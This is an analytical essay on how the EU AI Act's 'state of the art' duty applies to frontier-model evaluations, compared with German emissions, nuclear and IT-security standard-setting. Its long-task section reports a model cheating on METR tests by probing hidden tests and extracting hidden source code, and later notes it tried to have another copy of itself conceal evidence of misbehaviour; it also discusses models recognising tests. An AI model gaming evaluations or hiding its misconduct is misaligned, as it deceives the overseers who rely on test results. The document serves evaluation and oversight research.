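Benchmarks have the best claim to general acceptance. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, contains 500 programming problems from open-source software. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to remove bad problems. Each problem is based on a real bug that a programmer later fixed. The model receives the bug report and the old code and must write its own fix, which hidden tests check. After the benchmark was published, developers across the industry reported their scores on it when they released new models.

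In 2025, SWE-bench Verified had a good claim to meet the generally accepted rules of technology, since most of the field used it and it had tracked real progress. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it no longer tracks that progress. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each problem, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed.

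That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. The benchmark therefore had little room left to show that one model was better than another. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 usually solved.

OpenAI also used one of its models to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a problem's identification number alone. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test for its models' failures, but it also published evidence that its own model had been trained on some of the answers, which makes that model's successes less impressive.

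OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, but withdrew that advice later in 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

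Yet the best models' pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 percentage points, so at least 10 points, or about 75 tasks, must come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so incomplete that an unfinished repair could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

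A provider that switched to SWE-bench Pro in March 2026 had good reason to call it state of the art, but no longer did by the autumn. A method usually loses that status because a better one replaces it, but OpenAI named no replacement and only hoped that software developers would build new benchmarks. The best available test can therefore be worse than the best one a year earlier, which makes a state-of-the-art duty easier to satisfy while models become more capable.

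### Benchmarks with secret questions

Evaluators can stop models from memorising the answers by keeping the questions secret. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this with FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems. The hardest group, Tier 4, consists mainly of problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers drew from their own research.

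But secrecy also hides mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so 42% of the whole set contained errors. According to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026), Epoch began its audit after OpenAI found more errors than expected. OpenAI could notice them because it had funded the benchmark and could see many of the problems.

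The news report also shows how quickly a hard test can become too easy for the best models. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. On the 43 problems left after the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the last figure to 98%. In September 2026, Astra solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch called the tier saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer distinguish the strongest models.

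Skill in mathematics is not itself a systemic risk, but tests of dangerous skills can saturate in the same way. A saturated hacking test can still be useful for a weaker model, because failing nearly all of it helps show that the model lacks those skills. The same test can therefore be state of the art for one provider's model and inadequate for another's.

Secret questions also make it harder to say whether a test is "available". According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems then in Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. Competitors can't buy the questions, but Epoch can run the test on their models. Access to the evaluator should be enough to make a test of this kind available.

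OpenAI could see 28 of the problems but not the other 20. If this access had helped its models, they should do better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the access helped.

Epoch already has a harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which consists of 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. Models cannot have memorized the answers, because nobody had found them. The AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. All models work alone on the same problems with a budget of USD 300 each, so the comparison is fairer than one between companies' own demonstrations.

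Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models in the first round scored 0%, so their scores can't show which of the four is strongest. A benchmark is most informative after models start solving some of its problems and before they solve nearly all of them. Tier 4 went from a best score of 5% to saturation in 14 months.

### Long tasks and cheating

Long tasks are closer to the work that people worry a model might do unsupervised. METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced models, gives them software tasks and compares the results with the time a skilled person needs. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model that completes half of the tasks that take a programmer three hours has a three-hour horizon.

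METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, so the estimate is rough but usable.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the same kind of test on GPT-5.6 Sol and could not get a usable figure. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

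The result depends on how testers score such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given, beyond the reliable range |

None of these treatments is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

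Long tasks are still usable as a method, because testers can fix the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR believes the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat. But a provider can't call a figure state of the art merely because METR's method produced a sound one for an earlier model.

### Trials with people

A human uplift study can be a randomised trial, a design medical researchers have long accepted. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran one in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work. Of those with a language model to help them, 5.2% completed it, compared with 6.6% of those without one.

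The trial was rigorous, but its main comparison involves very few successes. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages mean that four people succeeded with a model and five without. Two more successes in the group with a model would have reversed the order. The trial therefore shows no sign of a large benefit, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

The bigger limitation for a provider in late 2026 is that the trial used models from mid-2025, so the result provides little information about a model more than a year newer. The provider could cite the trial as evidence that the method is practically suitable, but it would have to run a new trial to learn about its own model.

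Few providers could justify leaving out such trials by saying that their competitors do too. Ziosi and colleagues find that tests with representative numbers of people are uncommon beyond basic red-teaming, which suggests that they are not generally accepted. But a method can be state of the art without general acceptance, and a company that can train a frontier model has access to laboratories and volunteers. Cost is a weak excuse under Article 55, especially where the danger is severe.

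The time a trial takes is a better argument for not running one on every model, since a model might be obsolete before a long trial finishes. A provider could reasonably use faster tests to decide whether the danger is plausible, and reserve the trial for models where it is.

### A practice network run by a government

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models' hacking skills on a "cyber range", a practice network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The range shows whether a model can connect separate skills. A model might find a weak password and know how to copy a database, but fail to get from the first computer to the second. Testers can also see how far an incomplete attack got, such as step 15, which a pass-or-fail result would not show.

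The Institute's range is hard to class as available, because providers can't buy it as they would buy a filter, and an EU provider has no evident right to have a British authority test its model. If the Institute tests only models it chooses, its range is not generally available on the market.

But the provider may still have to use a range. Any company with good security engineers could copy the method used in the 32-step network by building its own. Under German emissions law, it matters whether comparable processes have already succeeded in operation, and by analogy the Institute's experience could help prove that a similar range is suitable. The provider would then have to run a test of comparable quality, even without access to the 32-step network.

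However, an outside copy of the Institute's range may be much weaker if the range depends on classified knowledge of how real attackers work. Ziosi and colleagues note that realistic national security tests can themselves be a security risk, so a government has good reason not to publish everything a competitor would need to copy them.

### Whether a model recognises that it is being tested

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would in ordinary use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

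Testers can look for signs that a model recognises a test by reading its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes before answering. METR had access to the raw chain of thought for GPT-5.6 Sol and observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. If a model writes that a task looks like a test, testers have good evidence that it has recognised one, but they still don't know whether it would otherwise have behaved differently. To find out, they would have to compare its behaviour in similar situations that look more and less like tests.

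A chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is much weaker evidence than one that does. The model may not have recognised the test, or it may have recognised it without writing so. OpenAI avoids training its models against their chains of thought so that they have less reason to hide their intentions there. This makes the chains of thought better evidence, though still incomplete.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring because testers could see it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers could not check for this in an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

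Reading the chain of thought can therefore be a state-of-the-art way to detect test recognition, at least for a provider that has the full text. The evidence does not support calling any method state of the art for ruling it out. The next table gives the most defensible classification of all these methods for the strongest models of late 2026.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
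| Public coding benchmarks | Long in general use | Flawed tasks and remembered answers | Formerly an accepted rule, now below the state of the art |
| Benchmarks with secret questions | Hard to memorise | Saturation | State of the art until the model solves nearly everything |
| Long tasks | Close to real unsupervised work | Results depend on how testers score cheating | State of the art if testers deal with the cheating |
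| Randomised trials with people | Direct measure of the help a model gives | Slow, so results soon concern old models | State of the art |
| Multi-step cyber ranges | Show whether a model can connect its skills | The best range may be out of reach | State of the art where a provider can build or hire one |
| Reading the chain of thought for test recognition | Can reveal recognition | Cannot rule it out | State of the art for the first purpose only |

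### Assessing a model's autonomy in late 2026

Suppose a provider wants to release a model in November 2026 and must assess its autonomy, meaning its ability to carry out long projects without people. Some fear that a highly autonomous model could do AI research by itself and build stronger successors faster than anyone can supervise them. The provider's policy requires much stricter safeguards once a model's horizon passes 40 hours. Its testers get the same three results as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

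Whether the safeguards apply depends on how the model is scored. A score of 11.3 hours puts it below the threshold, while 71 hours puts it above and 270 hours far above.

Under the lowest grade, the generally accepted rules of technology, the provider could run the tests most of its competitors run, count cheating as failure in the usual way, and report 11.3 hours. A critic would object that even this grade requires a method to be proven in practice, and that this one has just failed. The provider could answer that the method worked on earlier models and that practitioners still use it. That might succeed, because this grade gives so much weight to professional opinion.

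Under the state-of-the-art standard, the provider could not report only the usual figure, because it can do better with available methods. It can examine the suspicious attempts, close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks. If the result is still unclear, it can report all three figures and look for other evidence.

METR did the last of these with GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not significantly more capable at software and research than the best existing models. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.

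That is a reasoned judgement, but it is weaker than a measurement. It relies on other tests and on the expectation that progress will follow its trend, so it would miss a sudden jump in ability that those tests missed. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reports that the company's review did not change METR's conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

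A provider that does all this and finds no better test on the market has met a state-of-the-art evaluation duty, although it still does not know its model's horizon. Whether it may then release the model depends on a separate rule, such as the Code's requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable.

Under the state of science and technology, by contrast, the authority must refuse permission if no valid measure of autonomy exists and scientific findings show that nobody can exclude serious harm without one.

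One way for the provider to avoid this result would be to show that something else practically excludes the harm, for instance that the model will run only in a sealed facility with no outside connection. That would hardly help a company that wants to sell access to the public.

The provider could also argue that the danger is conjecture, which an authority may disregard even under the strictest grade. But in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of its misbehaviour, though this falls far short of escaping human control. The authority would have to decide whether such findings are well enough established to make a valid test necessary. If they were, the provider could not release the model until someone invented one.

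### A method that only one company has

A competitor of the provider may already have a better autonomy test and be keeping it secret. Whether that test is part of the state of the art depends partly on what is secret.

Often, only an evaluation's questions or software are unavailable to other companies. OpenAI, for example, monitors how its new models behave when its staff use them, and this revealed some of the incidents it shared with METR. Other companies can't use OpenAI's monitoring system, but they know that such monitoring works and can build their own, so the method is available to them even though nobody sells the tool.

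If the method itself is secret, competitors don't have to use it. The AI Office might know of it from the owner's confidential report, but it could hardly fault another company for not using a method the Office wasn't allowed to disclose.

It is less clear whether the owner must use its own method. Schmitz describes availability both in terms of the market in general and in terms of what the particular operator can obtain, and the two descriptions lead to opposite answers. The second gives the better result here, because the availability requirement protects companies from having to use what they can't get, and the owner does not need that protection.

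If a company has tested an evaluation method thoroughly and relies on it for its own decisions, it is hard to see why the law should accept a worse evaluation from that company. The company could object that requiring the better method punishes research, because a company that invents a better test would have to do more than one that invents nothing. Companies might then stop inventing better tests. It could also object that the Code treats methods "more innovative" than the state of the art as optional, but that wording helps the company only if its method is still experimental.

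The dispute matters mainly if a company doesn't use its best test. Once the company has run the test and found a danger, it has to deal with the result whatever the test's grade, because it can no longer honestly claim that the risk is acceptable.

A secret test can also help its owner, if the owner can prove that it works. Outside testers would need to examine the method without leaking it, and they may have secret questions that they want to keep from the owner. Ziosi and colleagues call this problem "mutual privacy" and say it remains broadly unexplored, despite proposals for secure facilities and encrypted tests. Epoch's 20 withheld problems are a simple version of a solution. The owner could let an outsider prepare a few cases whose answers the owner doesn't know, and the outsider could then count how many the secret test gets right.

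### Proof when the feared harm has not happened

Such a check requires cases with known answers, and nobody has any for the most serious dangers. No AI model is known to have caused a pandemic, so nobody can check a test for that danger against real cases the way an engineer can check a filter by measuring the dust that passes through it. Ziosi and colleagues list identifying events without historical precedent as an open problem, and they note that databases of past AI incidents tend to contain what attracted public attention.

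A record of safe releases does not show that a test can detect dangerous models. Suppose a company has used the same test before ten releases and no disaster followed. If each release had carried a 10% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 35% chance that all ten went well. The record would look the same whether the test had correctly cleared ten harmless models or had missed a dangerous one that nobody happened to misuse.

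Nuclear engineers had a similar problem, because they had to estimate how likely meltdowns were without waiting for them to happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes how the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller, observable events. If each of two cooling pumps fails once in 100 starts, and the failures are independent, engineers can calculate that both will fail together once in 10,000 starts, even if they have never seen that happen.

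Evaluators can borrow part of this approach. For example, an attack on a power company might require a model to find a way in, move between computers and take over the controls, and evaluators can test each step separately. They can also check the test itself by confirming that professional hackers pass and beginners fail, or by training a model to hide an ability and seeing whether the test detects it.

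For "practical suitability", Marburger required only that experimental testing make a solution's suitability appear assured. An evaluation method can meet this condition if experiments show that it reliably detects the ability it is supposed to detect. Similarly, a manufacturer can prove that a smoke detector works by blowing smoke at it, without starting a fire.

The comparison with a smoke detector is imperfect because fires are known to produce smoke, but nobody has established which measurable abilities come before an AI disaster. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear engineers can specify and limit the ways a plant may fail, while developers of general-purpose AI cannot. They also find no consensus on what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling. A test can therefore be proven for the dangers its designers considered and still miss one that leads to disaster.

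On the German scale, a method normally becomes easier to classify as it ages, because years of use turn a promising technique into an accepted rule. Years of use may make a test of catastrophic danger more widely accepted without doing much to prove that it works, since the event that would expose a bad test has not occurred. Such a test can reach the middle grade through experiments but then have no reliable way to qualify for the lowest grade, that of accepted rules. If providers treat it as an accepted rule anyway, they are relying on one another's opinion.

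## How emissions, nuclear and IT security law settle what the state of the art is

Emissions, nuclear and IT security laws also use open terms, but in each field a group of experts has written down what the term currently means. The operator of a waste treatment plant can therefore look up how clean its exhaust has to be, and operators of reactors and waterworks can look up much of what their duties require. The groups differ in who takes part, what evidence they use and how binding their documents are.

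### Industrial emissions: measurements from working plants

Under EU emissions law, large plants are expected to match the "best available techniques" (BAT), which in German law are the minimum for the state of the art. A European Commission office in Seville coordinates the search for these techniques and publishes the results in reference documents. According to the Commission's *BAT reference documents*, most of these documents cover a single industry, while a few cover topics common to many industries, such as energy efficiency.

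The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012) sets out the procedure. A technical working group carries out most of it, with members from national governments, the industry, environmental organisations and the Commission. To revise an existing document, the Seville office first asks the members what they want to change. About five months in, they meet to agree on the document's scope and the data they need. For waste treatment, this meeting lasted four days in November 2013, and the European IPPC Bureau's *Kick-off meeting of the Technical Working Group (TWG)* (2013) lists its conclusions, starting with those on scope.

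The members then have six months to send in evidence. For each technique, they look for measured emissions from plants that use it and perform well. The figures should come with details of how the plant took its samples and how it was running, since a furnace may give off less dust at half capacity than at full load. The group also collects costs, where relevant in euros per tonne of pollutant removed. A filter that costs EUR 100,000 a year and catches 50 tonnes of dust in that time costs EUR 2,000 per tonne.

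Members can see and comment on one another's data on a shared website, so an environmental organisation can question an industry's figures before the group draws any conclusion from them.

The office spends four to six months on a draft and gives the group two or three months to comment. Three to five months later, the group holds a final meeting to seek consensus. The document can record the views of members who still disagree. The final draft takes another four months. A revision takes 24 to 29 months in all, and a new document takes 31 to 39 because it normally goes through two drafts.

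A wider forum of governments, industries and environmental organisations then gives an opinion, which the Commission publishes. Finally, the Commission submits the most important part, the "BAT conclusions", to a committee of national representatives and adopts it as a decision.

The conclusions have legal force because authorities must use them as the reference when they set a plant's permit conditions. They include the emission levels that plants achieve with the best available techniques. An operator can choose different equipment if its emissions stay within its permit limits. The rest of the reference document describes techniques but does not oblige anyone to use them.

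When the Commission adopts new conclusions for an industry, the authorities also reconsider existing permits. An operator therefore can't rely indefinitely on technology that was good enough when it built the plant.

The Commission aims to update each document within eight years. The deadline for data falls 13 to 18 months before the final draft, so the newest measurements may be more than nine years old by the end of those eight years.

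### The 2024 revision of the emissions rules

Emission levels in the conclusions are usually ranges, because the same technique performs differently in different plants. If the range for dust is 2 to 10 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas, an authority could set the permit limit at 10, the least strict figure, without asking whether the plant could do better. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024) criticises this practice for discouraging the cleanest companies from investing in better techniques.

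Under the revised rules, the authority should set the strictest limit that the particular plant can achieve. In the example, the operator can no longer stay at 10 milligrams simply because it prefers to. It has to examine whether its plant could reach 2. If it demonstrates that the best available techniques would only bring the plant down to 4, the limit is 4.

The law still allows a weaker limit where the cost of following the conclusions would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit. The working group has already considered whether the industry as a whole can afford a technique, so cost is considered a second time for the individual plant.

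An official evaluation found the system "not dynamic enough", so the directive also provides for an innovation centre to study new techniques, but only those that developers have at least demonstrated in realistic conditions. This sets a fairly definite minimum standard for calling a technique "promising but unproven", which the German definition of practical suitability lacks.

Companies will be more willing to hand over data if their competitors can't see it, so the directive calls for rules on confidential information. Participants may not pass such information to companies or trade associations with an economic interest in the industry. For the most serious breaches, national law must set a maximum fine of at least 3% of the operator's annual turnover in the EU. Member states had until 1 July 2026 to put the changes into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Industrial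 Emissions Directive*.

### Nuclear safety: standards that need almost everyone's consent

German nuclear law requires the precautions necessary under the state of science and technology, the strictest of the three grades. According to the *Handbuch über die Zusammenarbeit zwischen Bund und Ländern im Atomrecht* (2025), a handbook agreed between the federal environment ministry and the authorities of the German states, the state authority must work out these precautions for each plant. It can draw on detailed standards from the Nuclear Safety Standards Commission (Kerntechnischer Ausschuss, KTA) on subjects such as materials, reactor design and monitoring.

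*Recommendations and other regulations*, a page on the German governments' nuclear safety portal, says the environment ministry appoints the KTA's 35 members, seven from each of five groups. Four are the manufacturers, the operators, the supervisory authorities and the technical experts who advise on licences. The fifth represents other interests, including trade unions and liability insurers, according to *Nuclear Safety Standards Commission (KTA)* (2018) from BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. Insurers have their own reason to want strict standards, since they may have to pay for an accident.

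Subcommittees and working parties draft each standard from experience in the field. The full commission then votes. Adoption requires five-sixths of the members, or 30 of 35, so six opponents can stop a standard. If all seven operators object to an expensive safeguard, the other 28 members can't outvote them. The supervisory authorities can also block a standard they consider too lax.

Such a high threshold makes a standard credible, because a company can hardly call a requirement unrealistic when most of the operators' own representatives accepted it. But the KTA writes standards only where the experts' views are already converging, so the authorities get the least help on questions where the experts disagree.

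The KTA's method also fits awkwardly with the state of science and technology. Under that grade, a well-tested finding counts even if only an outsider defends it, while a KTA standard reflects what nearly everyone accepts. If a new experiment shows that a type of weld cracks early, an authority may have to act on it long before 30 KTA members agree on a new text.

German law deals with this by not making the standards fully binding. *Safety Standards of KTA*, published by the environment ministry (BMUV), explains that lawyers treat them as expert opinions given in advance. An authority can start from the standard instead of calling a witness to explain what science requires of a pressure vessel. An operator that follows the standard has "generally" taken the necessary precautions, a wording that allows for exceptions. The ministry adds that the KTA's work does not restrict what the authorities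 may do.

The ministry also consults the Reactor Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, and the state authorities then decide whether the commission's recommendations call for action at a particular plant. Ordinary industrial standards, such as those from DIN, the German standards institute, apply as a minimum.

Even the last step in adopting a KTA standard, the ministry's announcement, can take months. The KTA adopted a set of revised standards on 22 November 2022, and the ministry (BMUV) announced them almost seven months later, on 13 June 2023, in its *Bekanntmachung von sicherheitstechnischen Regeln des Kerntechnischen Ausschusses* (2023).

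The whole collection took far longer to build. An early account, *Nuclear Safety Standards Commission of the Federal Republic of Germany*, reports that 45 of 112 planned standards were finished. The programme later reached 97. Germany no longer licenses new nuclear power stations, and the ministry reports that nine of the standards have dropped out of the revision process.

### IT security: a guideline without legal force

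Germany's IT Security Act took effect in July 2015. It required operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water suppliers, to keep their IT security at the state of the art, but did not define the term. The IT security association TeleTrusT set up a task force to help companies work out what it meant. The group published its first guideline in 2016, according to TeleTrusT's *Task Force "State of the art (in IT security)"*. Schmitz cites an English edition that TeleTrusT produced with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

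Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023, English edition) explain how the task force rates a technical measure, such as disk encryption. Someone first describes the measure on a standard form. IT security experts then rate it anonymously on an online platform, answering questions about how far specialists recognise it and how well proven it is in practice. Each question has three possible answers, one for each of the three German grades, and the experts must give reasons for their choice.

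The task force turns the answers into average scores and plots the measure by recognition and practical proof. Measures that score high on both belong to the generally accepted rules of technology, and less established ones fall into the two grades above.

Suppose several companies have sold a new method for detecting stolen passwords for a year. Specialists know it and think well of it, but few customers have used it for long. The method would probably fall in the middle of the chart and count as state of the art.

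A panel from the task force discusses the ratings and decides whether to include the contribution. If it refuses, it gives the author reasons, and the author can revise and resubmit the text.

This procedure is quick and open to inspection, but it relies on opinion much more than the Seville process does. An emissions expert who doubts a filter's performance can ask for the plant's measurements. But the TeleTrusT raters have no common unit for security, so they must judge how convincing a measure's record is. The guideline also assumes that a measure suits its purpose and leaves each company to check this for its own systems. It leaves out cost because what is economical also depends on the company.

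The contributors have commercial interests as well. Many work for security companies, including CrowdStrike. It sells software that detects attacks on individual computers, and the 2023 edition has a chapter on that type of product. Anonymous rating and written reasons make it harder for a vendor to promote its own product, but no government, customer or consumer organisation has a guaranteed vote, as members of the KTA do.

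TeleTrusT aims to publish a new edition of *"State of the art" in IT security* every two years, with smaller revisions in between. The latest edition appeared in June 2025. According to *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), an article by the law firm Clyde & Co, this edition covers protection for AI systems against threats such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

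No law requires anyone to follow the guideline, but Clyde & Co reports that auditors, buyers and supervisory authorities often refer to it, and the firm expects courts to do the same. The Irish authority that fined Meta over its password logs had already mentioned it. A company can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

The guideline's influence probably owes a lot to the lack of alternatives. A judge who has to decide whether a company's encryption was state of the art needs an account of what was on the market, and the guideline provides one, with a published method and reasons. A company that has ignored it will at least have to explain why its own choice was as good. But an expert witness with better evidence can contradict the guideline, and its publishers call it only a starting point that does not replace assessing the individual case.

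### Standards that an industry proposes for itself

Under the German rules that Bartels and colleagues describe, a critical infrastructure industry can also propose its own security standard, and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) decides whether to approve it. Under the BSI's draft guide, the industry defines what the standard should protect, looks for weaknesses typical of the sector, analyses the risks and then chooses suitable measures. The water industry obtained the first approval on 1 August 2017, for an information sheet and a security manual with yearly updates.

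Schmitz warns that industry associations have an interest in getting approval for whatever they already consider best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. An association of waterworks, for example, represents the companies that would have to pay for new equipment, so it is easiest for the association to propose what most members have already installed. The BSI's draft guide makes this more likely because it calls for measures based on the sector's typical "best practice".

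The BSI's approval is supposed to prevent that. But Bartels and colleagues complain that it is unclear how the water industry selected its measures and what criteria the BSI used to approve them. They are not neutral, since their association publishes its own account of the state of the art. Still, their criticism is fair, because without published criteria outsiders can't tell whether a standard is demanding or just convenient.

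A government can avoid the problem by writing the rules itself. Schmitz cites France, where ministerial orders can set security rules for essential services. Officials can update such an order faster than parliament can amend a statute, but they need enough technical knowledge to write it without depending on the industry.

The table compares the four arrangements.

| | Seville process | KTA standards | TeleTrusT guideline | German sector standards |
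|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts? | The Seville office, with governments, industry and environmental organisations | Expert subcommittees and working parties | Mostly security companies, consultants and lawyers | The industry |
| Who decides? | The Commission, after a committee of national representatives gives its opinion | The KTA, by a five-sixths majority | A panel from the task force | The BSI |
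| What is the evidence? | Emissions and costs from working plants | Operating experience and expert agreement | Expert ratings of recognition and practical proof | A risk analysis for the sector, with unclear criteria for approval |
| How long does an update take? | 24 to 29 months, ideally at least every eight years | Almost seven months for publication alone in 2022–23 | New edition planned every two years | Yearly in the water industry |
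| What is the legal effect? | Authorities must base permits on the conclusions | Treated as expert opinion given in advance | None, but auditors and authorities use it | Official approval as a way to meet the duty |

### What each arrangement depends on

The Seville process works because an industry has many similar plants whose emissions can be compared in the same units, such as milligrams of dust, so the working group does not have to agree each time on what "clean" means. If 20 plants use one filter and 20 use another, the group can see which plants are cleaner and roughly what the difference costs. Industrial equipment also lasts for many years, so a document that takes more than two years to revise is still useful when it appears.

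Nuclear safety lacks some of these advantages. Germany never had many reactors, and severe accidents are too rare to be used to compare plants. But engineers can test reactor parts such as pumps, welds and pressure vessels. The KTA could also build on existing rules, including an American engineering code that it used as a model for component design. Reactors also run for decades, which gives the KTA's 35 members time to agree despite their opposing interests.

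IT security changes much faster, and a new attack can suddenly make a widely used measure worthless. However, companies use similar products and attackers keep testing them, so specialists soon hear about many of the failures. Their opinions are therefore worth collecting even without a unit of measurement. TeleTrusT can update its guideline quickly partly because nobody needs a permit based on it. If its ratings decided which products companies could lawfully use, vendors would have much more reason to dispute them.

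The water industry based its standard on the BSI's own catalogue of basic security measures, so the BSI already knew the subject and could compare the proposal with its catalogue. An authority without such a catalogue would have to rely more on what the industry told it, and Schmitz's warning would apply to it more strongly.

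## Who could establish the state of the art in frontier AI evaluation

Frontier AI evaluation has no equivalent of the Seville documents or the German nuclear standards. Several bodies could write one, but only some have a legal mandate, and the rest would have to rely on their reputation.

A suitable body needs a mandate, so that its findings count in a dispute about Article 55. It has to be able to tell a good test from a bad one, and it needs access to the models and to companies' unpublished methods. It should not depend on the providers whose work it judges.

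The body that establishes the state of the art also has to work quickly. Models saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath within 14 months of its release, while the Seville office needs at least 24 months to revise a document. At that pace, a working group that started when the tier was released would not have finished before the tier stopped being useful.

### Providers acting together

The companies that build frontier models know the most about testing them. Each knows its own unpublished methods, can test a model long before outsiders see it, and can change a method without asking anyone. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and it publishes reports and briefs on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

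The AI Act gives the Forum no role. Under the Code, agreement among providers can make a method best practice, but not state of the art.

Provider practice is still useful evidence. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared companies' documents with a draft of the Code and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. This suggests that those measures were feasible, since several companies had already described something similar. It is weak evidence that the measures work, and a survey of company documents cannot identify methods that none of the documents mention.

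The obvious weakness is the companies' lack of independence. Suppose six companies have to choose between a two-week automated test and a six-month trial with people. Even if they are all honest, they could prefer the short test because each gives the delay slightly more weight than an outsider would.

### Standards bodies

European standards bodies could give the clearest legal answer. If the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main ones, for a harmonised standard on model evaluation and accepted the result, a provider that followed it would have a presumption of conformity. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025) points out that such a standard could supersede the entire Code.

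The Commission would have to request a standard, and the committees would have to deliver one. Engineers have measured accuracy for decades, yet the standard on accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems was still being drafted in 2026, two years after the Act. A standard for testing whether a model deliberately underperforms would have much less earlier work to build on. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* therefore suggests that a regularly updated code may suit the field better than formal standardisation.

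The committee's competence and independence depend on who joins it. Few people are experts on frontier evaluation, and many of them work for providers. Excluding those who do might lead to a poor standard, but if they make up most of the committee, it might write a standard that favors providers.

International standards have less legal force in the EU, but they could make one evaluation usable in several countries. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that regulators should be able to interpret results produced by evaluators in other countries. If meeting EU expectations then costs less than preparing separate evidence for each country, companies elsewhere will adopt the European method. He also mentions AILuminate, a standardised safety benchmark covering twelve categories of hazard. It comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium, so a shared test can be developed before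 there is an official standard.

### The AI Office

The AI Office has the broadest mandate, and it can shape the standard in at least four ways. The simplest is to issue guidance on the Act. Signatories accept in Recital (i) of the Code that the Code must be interpreted in accordance with any such guidance. They would find the guidance hard to ignore, although it cannot change the Act and courts may read Article 55 differently.

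The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, examines the wording, context and purpose of Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It also compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into priorities and a checklist. A similarly detailed report on Measure 3.2 could explain what makes an evaluation state of the art. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that it was guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time that takes.

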